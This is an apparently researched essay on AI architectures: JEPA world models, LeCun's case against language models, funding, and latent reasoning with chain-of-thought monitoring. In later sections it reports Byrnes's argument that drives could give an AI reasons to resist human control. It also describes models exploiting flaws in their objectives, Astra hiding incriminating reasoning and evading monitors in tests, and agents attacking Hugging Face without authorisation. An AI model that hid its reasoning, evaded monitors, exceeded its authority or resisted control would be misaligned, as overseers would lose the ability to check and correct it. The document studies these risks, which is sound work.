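At Meta, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained the V-JEPA 2 encoders, which have up to a billion parameters, on more than a million hours of internet video. The model receives a clip with parts missing and predicts the representation of those parts. A second copy of the encoder supplies the targets. Its parameters are a slow moving average of the first's, and backpropagation does not pass through it, so the model cannot lower its error by adjusting the targets directly. Producing the same output for every clip would still give zero error, but in practice training did not lead to this.

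V-JEPA 2's encoder and predictor are both transformers, so it can use existing kernels. It is less an alternative to the transformer than to the practice of training transformers to generate text or pixels. It also leaves out the latent variable z and makes a single prediction for each missing part, so it cannot represent both branches of LeCun's fork. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) describes a variant that can represent several possible futures, but only in theory and in toy experiments.

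V-JEPA 2 was especially good at recognising movement. On a test of everyday actions with objects, it scored 77.3 percent, compared with 69.7 for the best rival the team tested in the same way. On ImageNet, which uses still images, it scored 85.1 percent, while a model trained on captioned images scored 88.0. The rivals were trained on different data, so the differences in scores can't be attributed to the training objective alone.

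For robotics, the team froze the encoder and trained a new 300-million-parameter predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm and records of its movements. The user gives the system a photograph of the goal. The planner tries hundreds of possible movements in the model, keeps those whose predicted results are closest to the photograph's representation, and tries variations on them. After the arm makes one move, the planner repeats the search. Assran and colleagues tested the system in two laboratories absent from the training data, with ten attempts at each task in each laboratory. Octo, the rival system in the table, learned by imitating recorded demonstrations.

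| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

The team also adapted Cosmos, Nvidia's video generator, to control the arm. It took four minutes to choose each movement, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2, and never completed a pick-and-place task. This directly supports LeCun's view that generating pixels wastes effort in planning. However, Meta's researchers adapted Cosmos themselves and knew of no earlier attempt to control a robot with it, so specialists might get better results.

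V-JEPA 2 also needed human help. The researchers tried different camera positions until they found one that worked, and for pick-and-place tasks they supplied photographs of two intermediate steps. Without those photographs, the planner would have to plan further ahead, which causes its errors to accumulate and the number of possible action sequences to grow exponentially.

### Weaknesses found in 2026

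In March 2026, Lucas Maes, LeCun and three co-authors published *LeWorldModel* (2026), which describes a JEPA that learns directly from pixels. The model has only about 15 million parameters, according to *LLMs Predict Words. World Models Predict Physics* (2026), an informal test by outsiders. Studying such a small model takes little compute, and researchers published many follow-ups within months. The follow-ups mostly used simple simulations, such as Push-T, in which the system pushes a T-shaped block to a target.

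Several of the follow-ups found serious weaknesses. *stable-worldmodel* (2026) reports that most models planned much less successfully after even mild changes to the scene's appearance, and that their prediction errors were a poor guide to whether a plan would work. *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) gives a likely reason. The usual test checks predictions one step at a time on familiar data, but a planner feeds predictions back into the model over many steps and tries actions that rarely appeared in training. Prediction and planning were both much worse where the training data were sparse.

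Another weakness is the prediction target. LeWorldModel and its successors predict the representation of a single next frame, and a still picture does not show which way a ball is moving. *Frozen in a Frame* (2026) calls this a velocity blind spot and notes that none of the 2026 follow-ups it discusses had changed the target. Collapse is not fully solved either, since *AVL-JEPA* (2026) addresses models that lose information about cause and effect.

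Some failures look repairable. In *AdaJEPA* (2026), a model with frozen parameters failed in a maze when the physics changed, but succeeded again when it could keep learning during the task. *Stuck in Place* (November 2026) looks for ways to fix planners that stall, using mazes in which the moving object has a fifth of its usual mass or 20 times its usual damping.

In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026), LeCun, David Klindt and Randall Balestriero proved that LeJEPA, a version of JEPA with a simpler safeguard against collapse, recovers the true variables behind its data under certain conditions. The main condition, as Miller (2026) summarises it in *LeJEPA*, is that those variables follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. A variable with only two values, such as whether a door is open or shut, does not meet this condition. The model may still work outside these conditions,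 but the proof does not guarantee it.

Most of these results come from very small models, so they provide little evidence of how a JEPA would behave with a frontier laboratory's resources. But they weaken the claim that predicting representations is enough to produce a robust understanding of the world. Scale alone may not fix this lack of robustness, since V-JEPA 2 was trained on a million hours of video and was still sensitive to the camera's position.

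### LeCun's case against language models

LeCun calls it "simply false" that scaling up language models will bring them to human level. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) quotes him as saying the models are confined to the "discrete world of text" and cannot predict the consequences of their actions. Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026) reports his argument that a child learns more by watching the world than the largest chatbot learns from all the text online.

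If a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and the eyes send the brain two megabytes a second, the child has received roughly 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes. MiniMax's M2 trained on about the same amount, 29.2 trillion tokens at four bytes each, so LeCun's argument has to depend on what each kind of data contains. Video includes much that people never write down, such as how a cup tips when someone pushes its rim. But video is also highly repetitive, and text condenses centuries of other people's observations.

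LeCun's critics can point out that in 2026 the coding agent Zang and colleagues tested wrote most standard kernels correctly, and Moonshot's K3 helped to optimise its own kernels. Such work involves choosing a sequence of steps, checking results and changing course, which is hard to reconcile with a flat claim that language models cannot plan.

A defender of LeCun could answer that a programming agent does not need to predict consequences well, because it can run the code, read the error message and try again, whereas a robot that drops a glass cannot undo the mistake. Martin Hebert, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, makes a similar point in ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026), where he notes that chatbots cannot pick up a coffee mug. LeCun's claim therefore looks wrong for software and undecided for physical tasks.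 It is also hard to test as a claim about scaling, because today's agents add reinforcement learning and tools to next-token prediction. His company has also softened its position. It now presents world models as a complement to language models, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur, a French engineering publisher.

### Byrnes on the safety of the design

LeCun's paper describes the intrinsic cost as the source of the system's basic drives, and he has said that his design would be controllable. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on brain-like designs, argues in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023) that nobody knows how to write an intrinsic cost that would make the system controllable.

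His first objection is that drives such as hunger, pain and curiosity would give a capable system reasons to resist human control. A system that wants to keep its battery charged and realises that people might refuse to recharge it has a reason to secure its own supply. Removing these drives would not be enough, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more power and without being switched off. Curiosity may also be essential for learning.

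LeCun also suggested social drives, such as finding people's joy pleasant and their pain unpleasant. Byrnes imagines building these by paying people to rate video frames for how happy the humans in them look, then training a network to predict the ratings. A system that strapped people into beds and kept them on heroin might score very well. Both the network and the critic could also give wrong scores in situations unlike their training examples. The planner makes this worse because it searches for whatever scores best, so it will tend to find those errors.

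One commenter objected that the cost module would receive the world model's representations, not raw video. Byrnes accepted that this might reduce the network's errors, but thought it could make the examples much harder for people to label. Another reader proposed changes to the design in *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*. Byrnes's argument applies more to the full 2022 proposal than to anything LeCun's teams have built. V-JEPA 2 has no drives and no critic, and its only objective is to match a photograph.

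Byrnes chose LeCun's paper because it is an example of model-based reinforcement learning, his own speciality, and because he and LeCun share many assumptions about how advanced AI will work. He called LeCun better qualified than most to solve the problem, and worried that LeCun's public statements discouraged others from trying. A commenter stressed LeCun's prominence, calling him the "biggest name and loudest voice" among those who dismiss the risk. The post is an example of safety research on an architecture that may never dominate, but Byrnes did not justify his analysis by LeCun's position at a large laboratory or argue that a laboratory's backing makes such research more urgent.

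### What Meta paid for

Meta supported LeCun's programme for years. FAIR published a JEPA for images in 2023, one for video in 2024 and V-JEPA 2, which had 29 authors, in 2025. Meta also promoted his 2022 proposal on the Meta AI website, in *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*.

Meta's language models used far more computing power than its JEPA models. Assran and colleagues estimated that training their largest model at full resolution throughout would have taken about 60 GPU-years. Using lower resolution for part of the training cut this by a factor of 8.4, to about seven. Meta's 2024 model card for Llama 3.1 405B lists 30.84 million GPU-hours, or about 3,500 GPU-years, which is roughly 500 times as much GPU time, on faster chips. Both figures leave out earlier experiments, and a model with 400 times as many parameters needs more computation, so the ratio is not evidence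 that Meta turned down a request for a larger JEPA.

Meta's priorities were nevertheless moving away from LeCun's. It released its first Llama model in February 2023. By May 2025, LeCun was publicly advising researchers "Don't Work on LLMs" (Language Log, *AMI not AGI?*). The following month, Meta agreed to invest more than $14 billion in the data-labelling company Scale AI and recruited its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new superintelligence group. In October, Meta cut about 600 jobs in its AI division, including some at FAIR. LeCun told Mark Zuckerberg in November that he was leaving.

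### AMI Labs and other new companies

LeCun's new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, announced in March 2026 that it had raised $1.03 billion, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money. Tech Times calls this a seed round, a term usually used for much smaller sums. LeCun is executive chairman, and Alexandre LeBrun, who once worked under him at FAIR, runs the company from Paris. In June it had about a dozen employees and no product.

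AMI's funding round equals about 0.7 percent of the $145 billion at the top of Meta's range for capital spending in 2026, but the two sums cover different things. Meta's covers one year of spending on land, buildings and equipment, which will last for years and serve its advertising and social networks as well as its AI research. AMI's has to cover salaries and all other expenses until the company raises more, though it can all go towards one research programme, and AMI can rent computers instead of building data centres.

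The sum is large compared with what JEPA has received before. If AMI spent $500 million renting GPUs at an assumed $2 an hour each, it would get 250 million GPU-hours. That is about 4,000 times what the final training run of V-JEPA 2 used and eight times what that of Llama 3.1 405B used.

AMI is one of several new companies that reject the idea that scaling language models is enough. Fei-Fei Li, whose group created ImageNet, founded World Labs to model space and the behaviour of objects. Louis Castricato left a doctorate on language models to start Overworld, which builds video-game worlds that adapt to the player. Both companies produce scenes for people to look at, which is close to the kind of generation LeCun wants to avoid in planning. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at Google DeepMind, left to found Ineffable Intelligence, a London company pursuing reinforcement learning.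 He and Richard Sutton had argued in a 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, that AI systems should learn mainly from the results of their own actions. These founders disagree about what should come next, and each of their companies has a much smaller budget than the one behind language models.

### Influence without the main budget

LeCun's position at Meta secured a long-running research programme with a large team, robots and training runs that most universities could not afford, but it did not give him control of the company's largest runs. Hinton's reputation was similarly limited in what it could do for capsule networks at Google. LeCun's design had fewer technical handicaps, however. It beat its rivals on several tests and used standard transformer layers, so slow kernels cannot explain why it stayed small.

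Meta may still have made a reasonable choice. Language models already had hundreds of millions of users, while V-JEPA 2's main practical result was controlling a robot arm, which could often move a cup. The published gains from scale were also modest. Enlarging the encoder from 300 million to a billion parameters raised its average score on six recognition tests by 1.5 points, and using eleven times as many videos raised it by 1.0. Given these results, an executive could have doubted that a run 100 times larger would pay for itself.

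Investors outside Meta judged differently, and presumably gave LeCun's reputation a lot of weight, since AMI had no product to assess. This supports Liebowitz and Margolis's argument that someone who believes in a neglected technology can often find the money to develop it. LeCun took more than three years after publishing his proposal to leave Meta and raise that money, and in that time the software, data and skilled workforce for language models grew enormously. AMI can now afford to train a JEPA at a scale that Meta never tried. If it does and publishes the results, other laboratories will have much better evidence about whether the design was neglected or simply not good enough.

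## Reasoning in text and reasoning in hidden vectors

LeCun's designs plan with vectors, which are lists of numbers that people cannot read. Language models do most of their long reasoning in ordinary text, which companies read to check what the models are doing. A few laboratories are now deciding whether to keep this reasoning in text, since models might reason faster or better if they used hidden vectors instead. In September 2026, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI had taken a step toward hidden-vector reasoning with its new model GPT-6 Astra.

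### Chain of thought and latent reasoning

A transformer runs each token through a fixed number of layers, around 100 in a large modern model according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese*. Some problems need more steps than that. The usual solution is chain of thought, in which the model writes out its intermediate reasoning before it answers. To work out 17 × 24 + 389, it might write "17 × 24 = 408", then "408 + 389 = 797". Each new token gets another full run through the layers, with everything written so far as input.

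In latent reasoning, the model passes on its intermediate results as hidden vectors, the lists of numbers that its layers produce. Safety researchers often call this "neuralese". A text token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂(100,000), or about 17 bits, while a vector of 8,192 sixteen-bit numbers has room for 8,192 × 16 = 131,072 bits, as much as about 7,900 tokens.

A model may use far less of this capacity, because many slightly different vectors probably have the same effect on later layers. An ordinary transformer also carries forward more than its written tokens, since attention can use the keys and values of earlier positions. But this information moves only from lower layers to higher ones, so a result that first appears in the top layer can return to the bottom layer only as a token.

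### Coconut and looped transformers

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues at Meta and a university partner made the best-known early attempt to remove this restriction with Coconut, introduced in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024). In Coconut, the final hidden vector at one position becomes the next input, in place of a word, though the model still gives its answer in text. As *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026) explains, training begins with written reasoning and replaces more of the written steps with vectors at each stage.

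One such vector can represent several possible next steps, so the model can explore them together instead of committing to one. Using the small GPT-2 model, Coconut scored 97 percent on a logic test that required a lot of search, compared with 77.5 percent for written reasoning. On school mathematics problems, it scored 34 percent, while written reasoning scored 43 percent. Later studies have also used fairly small models. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), for instance, tested Coconut on models of up to 4 billion parameters.

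A related method, Soft Thinking, feeds back a mixture of word vectors. If the model gives "left" a probability of 0.6 and "right" 0.4, the next input is 0.6 times the vector for "left" plus 0.4 times the vector for "right".

A looped transformer, or recurrent-depth model, instead runs some of its layers several times before it produces a token. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a four-layer network that runs layers 2 and 3 three times (1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4), which gives it eight layers of processing with the parameters of four. Repeating layers adds no room for new knowledge, so it generally helps less than adding the same number of new layers. A looped transformer also passes no more information between positions than an ordinary transformer, whereas Coconut can continue a hidden chain across many positions.

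| Looped model | Year | Parameters | Passes through the loop | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn, by Jonas Geiping and colleagues | 2025 | 3.5 billion | About 32 in training, up to 64 in use | Reasoning scores improve with more passes |
| Ouro | 2025 | Up to 2.6 billion | 4 | Matches conventional models of up to 12 billion parameters |
| Loopie | 2026 | 20 billion, 2 billion active | 2 | About 30 percent faster than an unlooped model that does the same computation |

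The loop counts come from *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent*, a post whose author had an AI model summarise the literature and had not read most of the papers. The speed figure for Loopie is one commenter's reading of the paper. If these numbers are right, the larger models have used fewer passes, which suggests that using few passes is currently most efficient. In another 2026 experiment from the same summary, ordinary looped models of 318 million parameters got worse between three and six passes and failed at nine, though a stabilised version trained successfully with 12.

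Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*, writes that looped transformers can match ordinary ones with 50 to 90 percent less computing power, but does not name the studies behind that figure. The Loopie result suggests a smaller saving. Repeating a layer takes as much arithmetic as running a new one, so the most dependable saving is in parameter memory. Laboratories may also be able to add loops after pretraining, since *Unlocking the Power of Loops in Pretrained LLMs with Loop Residuals* (2026) deals with pretrained models.

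### Why text has lasted

Models can train on all the tokens of a written chain of reasoning in parallel, the same advantage that helped the transformer replace recurrent networks. Coconut-style vectors lose this advantage because the model has to compute each vector before it can start on the next. *An idea for avoiding neuralese architectures* includes the guess that leading companies had not adopted such methods because the gain was small compared with the loss of efficiency.

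Looped transformers avoid most of the problem because all positions can still go through the loop in parallel. They are therefore much easier to adopt, for some of the same reasons that hybrids that replace attention layers are.

*13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* points out that the disadvantage of hidden chains also shrinks in post-training, when companies reward a model for whole answers. There the model has to generate its reasoning step by step in either form. Text keeps some advantage, because the computer can still process a finished written chain in parallel when it updates the parameters. But as companies spend more on post-training, the compute needed for hidden reasoning falls relative to text.

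Training data gives text a more lasting advantage. People have written down a great deal of reasoning, and a model that learns to predict this writing learns to reason in a similar way. Nobody has a comparable collection of hidden vectors. Engineers can also read a written chain of reasoning to find where a wrong answer came from.

Kahn mentions that reasoning in hidden vectors has a commercial advantage, because competitors cannot train their own models on it. This advantage is probably small, since a company can also keep written reasoning from its customers, as OpenAI has done since its first reasoning model.

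### Reading the reasoning to oversee models

In an early test at OpenAI, GPT-4o monitored a more capable model, o3-mini, by reading its reasoning as it wrote code. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that this could be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone for catching the model exploiting flaws in its objectives. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face without authorisation, and their written reasoning was one of the few ways investigators could reconstruct what happened.

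*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called monitoring a model's chain of thought a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety. Its authors worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon and other organisations, and included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked developers to consider monitorability, meaning how well an observer can detect misbehaviour from the reasoning, when designing and training models. They made this recommendation as individual researchers, and it did not bind their employers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) later listed latent reasoning among four threats to monitorability, along with drift away from legible English and direct and indirect pressure from training.

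OpenAI tries to limit that pressure by keeping automated graders away from the chain of thought. In reinforcement learning, graders score a model's answers and actions. If they also penalised suspicious reasoning, the model might learn to leave it out and still misbehave. Pachocki (2026) writes in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI has "strived to maintain the rule of not supervising the reasoning process". The company hid its first reasoning model's chain of thought from users mainly so that the reasoning would not be under pressure to look acceptable.

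The rule is becoming harder to apply because models increasingly mix reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and graders have to check many of those messages. Companies can also break such a rule by mistake. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, Anthropic accidentally put training pressure on its models' written reasoning.

### What OpenAI said about Astra

The Information reported on 1 September 2026 that Astra uses recurrent depth. Pachocki replied that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current models was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", the company's 2023 model. Hashim (2026) notes in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that Pachocki did not deny the use of recurrence. If GPT-4 had 120 layers, a figure Astral Codex Ten uses as an illustration, Astra would have at most 240 layers of processing for each token and would still need written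 reasoning for long problems.

At least one frontier model therefore appears to use a limited form of latent reasoning, although OpenAI did not describe the design. No public evidence shows that any frontier model does most of its reasoning in hidden vectors, and OpenAI staff denied that Astra does. Outsiders know too little about other closed models to rule out that one of them does. Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı* relays a third-hand report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also discussed the technique.

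On 3 September, OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. The system card, the technical document released with the model, called the decrease in monitorability "substantial", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*. OpenAI stressed that the findings came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety restrictions overall.

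Researchers disagree about what caused the decline. Pachocki attributes it partly to models becoming better at reasoning about their own reasoning, and partly to pretraining that lets them do more without writing anything. He says the trend does not depend on changes in architecture. But Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* says the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor, and *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that the drop was too large for improved capability alone to explain. Raschka, in *OpenAI Astra looped transformers*, points out that a larger model without loops could also need fewer written steps. Training the same model with and without loops would help separate these explanations, but OpenAI's safety overview reports no such comparison.

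### Measuring hidden computation

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wants companies to disclose the longest chain of computation that their models can perform without passing through readable text. It adapted the measure from work at Google DeepMind. For an ordinary transformer, this depth is roughly

L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d is the length of the hidden vectors, n is the number of tokens in the text, and the brackets mean rounding up. A model with 100 layers, vectors of 8,192 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of

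100 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 8,600.

Running all the layers twice doubles the count to 17,200. A chain of 1,000 Coconut-style vectors raises it to 8.6 million. A written chain of any length leaves it at 8,600, because the count restarts at each token.

Among open-weight models that reason in text, Redwood found none that scored above 17,000 on this measure. It therefore separates Coconut from current practice by a wide margin, but a model with a few loops may score much like a deep ordinary one. The measure also does not show whether the text is truthful or intelligible. Its main practical advantage is that a company can calculate it before training, when the design is still easy to change. Redwood also notes that the linear-attention layers in Moonshot's K3 increase its hidden depth, so designs that save memory on long texts may make models somewhat harder to oversee.

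### Whether the text reflects the real reasoning

Written reasoning does not always show how a model reached its answer, which makes it less valuable to preserve. In 2025, Anthropic researchers added hints to test questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI has called chain of thought a "fundamentally unsound basis for safety".

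The main reply is that models need the text for hard problems. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) cites earlier work showing that written steps become a necessary part of the computation on sufficiently difficult tasks. Following a hint takes little reasoning, so a model can do it without writing anything down, but a long plan is much harder to complete that way. The Anthropic result is therefore good evidence that written reasoning is incomplete, but weaker evidence that it would leave out an elaborate scheme.

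This reply becomes weaker as models do more reasoning without writing it out. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that Astra could solve mathematics problems that take people about 30 minutes, with no written reasoning. The institute cautioned that some of the problems might have been in Astra's training data.

Hidden reasoning is also partly readable. One commenter on the post about Astra's loops converted Ouro's hidden state into a word after every pass and found that the word stayed the same for more than 95 percent of tokens. A monitor could focus on the remaining tokens, but this would often show only that the extra passes had changed the word, not why. For now, written reasoning seems to be more useful evidence, though it is incomplete.

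### How one laboratory could move the rest

A laboratory has its own reasons to keep its models' reasoning readable. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI announced plans to expand its chain-of-thought monitoring. Other companies and the public also benefit when a laboratory can detect problems in its models, but the laboratory has less reason to consider those benefits.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that readable reasoning is worth 2 to each of five laboratories, and that each laboratory that gives it up leaves every other laboratory worse off by 1. If reasoning in hidden vectors brings a gain of 1, no laboratory switches. If the gain rises to 3, each laboratory is better off by 1 if it switches, whatever the others do. But once all five have switched, each has also lost 4 because of the others, so each is worse off by 3 overall. Reasoning in text could therefore seem secure for years while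 the gain from switching is small, then disappear quickly after one laboratory finds a larger gain.

Several of the experts Kahn interviewed were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent it set. Academic researchers had already published the method, but a successful frontier model is much stronger evidence that it is worth using. Rivals cannot tell how much of Astra's performance comes from looping, and may overestimate the benefit. Pachocki said he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting".

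The published gains from looping are still modest, which gives laboratories some time. Companies also have their own reason to keep oversight, since one that cannot check a powerful model may be unable to use it for its most valuable work. Micah Carroll of OpenAI expects monitorability to become a major bottleneck for responsible developers, because the harm from any remaining misbehaviour grows as models become more capable.

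Voluntary commitments remain vague. In Astra's system card, OpenAI says it will not accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models are aligned, but *Astra is hard to monitor* criticises the company for not naming the limit. Korbak, who now works at OpenAI, wants frontier laboratories to jointly commit never to train a recurrent or otherwise unmonitorable model at that scale. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard with technical specifications. Pachocki favours mandatory safety requirements, enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies.

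Any such standard would have to limit total hidden computation, because a 240-layer model without loops can do about as much computation between written tokens as a 120-layer model that runs its layers twice. A ban on loops would be simpler to write, but it would not cover the 240-layer model.

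## What the cases have in common, and what publication data add

Latent reasoning is the latest of seven designs whose progress depended partly on something other than the idea itself:

| Design | Idea appeared | First scaled | What was missing | Who supplied it | Did rivals survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | 1958 | 2012 | A training method, then parallel chips and labelled images | Several independent inventors, the games industry, Fei-Fei Li's group | Symbolic AI lost most of its ground |
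| Mixture of experts | 1991 | 2017 | Software to spread experts over many chips | Google | Yes, conventional models continued |
| Linear attention and state-space models | Early 1990s | 2025 | Kernels and caching software | Moonshot, among others | Yes, often inside the same model |
| Transformer | 2017 | 2020 | Money for very large runs | OpenAI, using a design and code from Google | Recurrent networks faded, then returned in hybrids |
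| Capsule networks | 2017 | Never | Fast kernels and a remedy for inactive capsules | Nobody | Yes, and they won |
| JEPA | 2022 | Not yet | Money for a much larger run | AMI's investors, in 2026 | Yes |
| Latent reasoning | 2024 | 2026, in a limited form | Parallel training and examples to learn from | Looping keeps training parallel, but nobody has the examples | Yes, most models still reason in text |

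How long an idea took to be built at scale depends on what counts as the same idea. For linear attention, the delay is more than 30 years counting from Schmidhuber's fast weights, but less than three counting from Mamba to Moonshot's K3. A long delay is therefore weak evidence that researchers neglected a good design.

### Prestige and budgets

The people who had an idea often could not supply what it needed. AlexNet's chips, for example, came from the games industry. Companies that supplied what was missing usually had a practical reason. Google wanted cheaper translation, and Moonshot wanted to process long texts with less computation.

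Capsule networks and JEPA show that a famous advocate is not enough to get an architecture built at scale. Hinton and LeCun were as famous as anyone in AI, but neither man's company used his design in one of its largest training runs. OpenAI's leaders, by contrast, could commit the company's budget to GPT-3. A forecaster should therefore pay more attention to who controls the computing budget than to which architecture has the best-known advocate.

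Expert systems had the opposite problem. They had plenty of money and specialised tools, but they did not do what customers needed.

### Timing, selection and persistence in each case

The evidence is strongest for influence on timing. The neglect of neural networks probably delayed a working training method by about a decade. Google's engineering put mixtures of experts into use sooner, and OpenAI brought forward the first very large transformer, though Microsoft and others were already building bigger models. Meta may have delayed a large test of JEPA by several years, but nobody yet knows whether the design is promising enough to justify one.

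The evidence that a laboratory determined which design won is weaker. The transformer beat the LSTM largely on merit, although another design might have become standard if a different group had moved first. Moonshot's backing probably helped its form of linear attention spread ahead of similar alternatives. In both cases the candidates were close in quality, or nobody had compared them at scale. None of the seven cases shows a laboratory making a clearly worse design win, and Google's support for capsules did not bring them close to winning.

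Dominant approaches have persisted less than a strong theory of lock-in would predict. Symbolic AI lost its lead despite everything built around it. Several laboratories have replaced most of the attention layers in their models, although these hybrids, like mixtures of experts, kept the rest of the transformer. Reasoning in text has lasted mainly because models have so much written reasoning to learn from, a reason that has little to do with any one laboratory.

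### Failed ideas that nobody remembers

These seven designs are not a fair sample of the ideas that AI researchers have proposed, because each one either succeeded or had a famous supporter. Most neglected ideas had neither success nor a famous supporter, and many of them deserved to fail.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers neglect 100 ideas, of which five are good. Someone later revives four of the good ones, and historians write about them. They also write about two of the bad ones, because well-known people had backed them. A reader who sees only these six cases will conclude that two thirds of neglected ideas were good, when the true share is 5 percent. The reader also won't learn that the fifth good idea was lost, because nobody revived it and historians didn't write about it.

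This bias affects how researchers see their own work. Klinger and colleagues begin their paper with an interview in which the AI researcher Joshua Tenenbaum says he looks to backpropagation for inspiration because it accomplished little for decades. A researcher with an idea that will never work could take the same encouragement from that story.

The tests of transformer modifications at Google and Tencent come closer to a fair sample, because the researchers reported failures as well as successes. Few of the modifications helped, but most were small changes to an existing design, so the success rate for new architectures could be quite different.

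### Did AI research become narrower?

Data on the whole field include many unsuccessful projects. Klinger and colleagues started with 1.84 million papers posted by August 2020 on arXiv, a repository that does not require peer review. They picked out the AI papers and used a program to find groups of words that tend to appear in the same abstracts. They then discarded the groups that were too general or too hard to interpret, which left 557 topics.

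They then measured diversity in three ways. Balance is how evenly the papers divide among the topics. The Weitzman measure adds up how different the topics are from one another, however many papers each one has. The Rao-Stirling measure combines size and difference:

D = Σ pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ,

where pᵢ is topic i's share of the papers, dᵢⱼ is the distance between topics i and j, and the sum runs over all pairs. Two topics are close if they often appear in the same papers.

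In an invented example, language and vision are 0.2 apart, and symbolic logic is 0.9 from each. If each of the three topics has a third of the papers, D is 0.22. If logic shrinks to 10 percent and the others grow to 45 percent each, D falls to 0.12. The Weitzman measure stays the same, because all three topics still exist.

*A narrowing of AI research?* reports that balance and Rao-Stirling diversity rose strongly after 2012 and then stagnated from 2017. The Weitzman measure mostly grew and levelled off earlier. The results were broadly similar with another definition of AI, another topic model and equal numbers of papers from each year. Despite the paper's title, they are better evidence of a plateau in diversity than of a decline. The transformer is unlikely to have started the plateau, because Google published it only in 2017 and the design had not yet spread.

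Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026), in *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, found a different turning point. They sorted 494,311 conference and journal papers from 1990 to 2021 into 150 topics, and inequality in topic size fell until about 2012 and then rose. They call this consistent with the earlier finding of narrowing, but Klinger's measures of diversity were still rising between 2012 and 2017. The difference may arise because few AI researchers used arXiv before 2012. In Klinger's data, 94 percent of the AI papers date from after 2012, so some of the measured rise in diversity may come from new kinds of researchers starting to post there.

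Measures based on shares can also mislead when a field is growing. If a topic falls from 5 percent of 10,000 papers to 2 percent of 50,000, its share drops by more than half, but its output doubles from 500 papers to 1,000. Klinger and colleagues acknowledge that their measures may understate the range of ideas for this reason. They also accept that some diversity may be unproductive, for example if academics keep using old methods because they lack the skills or equipment for new ones.

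### How company research differs

In random samples of 1,000 papers from after 2015, research involving companies covered a narrower range than other research on every measure. Companies concentrated on language, vision, information retrieval and the infrastructure for deep learning. They did less work on symbolic methods, health, and the ethical and legal effects of AI.

The evidence is much weaker when individual organisations are compared. Klinger and colleagues used regressions on 188 organisations with at least 75 AI papers each to estimate how being a company affected research diversity in 2018 to 2020, allowing for how much each organisation published. They ran 18 versions, using three forms of each diversity measure. The estimated effect was negative in 15 versions, meaning companies' research was less diverse. Only five estimates, all negative, had a t-value (the estimate divided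 by its standard error) above 2 in size, a common threshold for statistical significance. The asterisks in the published table mark every estimate as at least weakly significant, including one with a t-value of −0.15, so the t-values are a safer guide.

Three of the five stronger results come from versions that estimate a separate effect for each organisation. Since Google was a company in all three years, an ordinary regression of this kind cannot separate the effect of being a company from the effect of being Google. That leaves two clear results among the nine simpler versions. Some of the narrowest organisations were universities, including MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon. Their close work with companies may have influenced their choice of topics, but large, well-funded groups of any kind may also be drawn to the same problems.

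Papers with at least one company author were also cited more, averaging 26.5 citations compared with 13.6 for the rest. Companies work on popular topics, but this explains only part of the difference. Using a statistical model, the team estimates that company papers receive about 2.5 times as many citations as other papers before adjusting for topic, and 2.1 times as many after.

### Papers with industry funding

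*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and co-authors, December 2025) examines who paid for research rather than who employed the researchers. It covers the acknowledgements in 49,811 papers from ten leading conferences between 1998 and 2022. The share of papers that acknowledged company funding rose from 4 percent in 2016 to 11 percent in 2020, then fell to 9 percent in 2022. The true share is probably higher, because researchers do not always mention their funding and a company's own staff may see no need to.

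For papers from 2018 to 2022, the differences in citations were large:

| Funding | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 4,801 | 86 | 304 |
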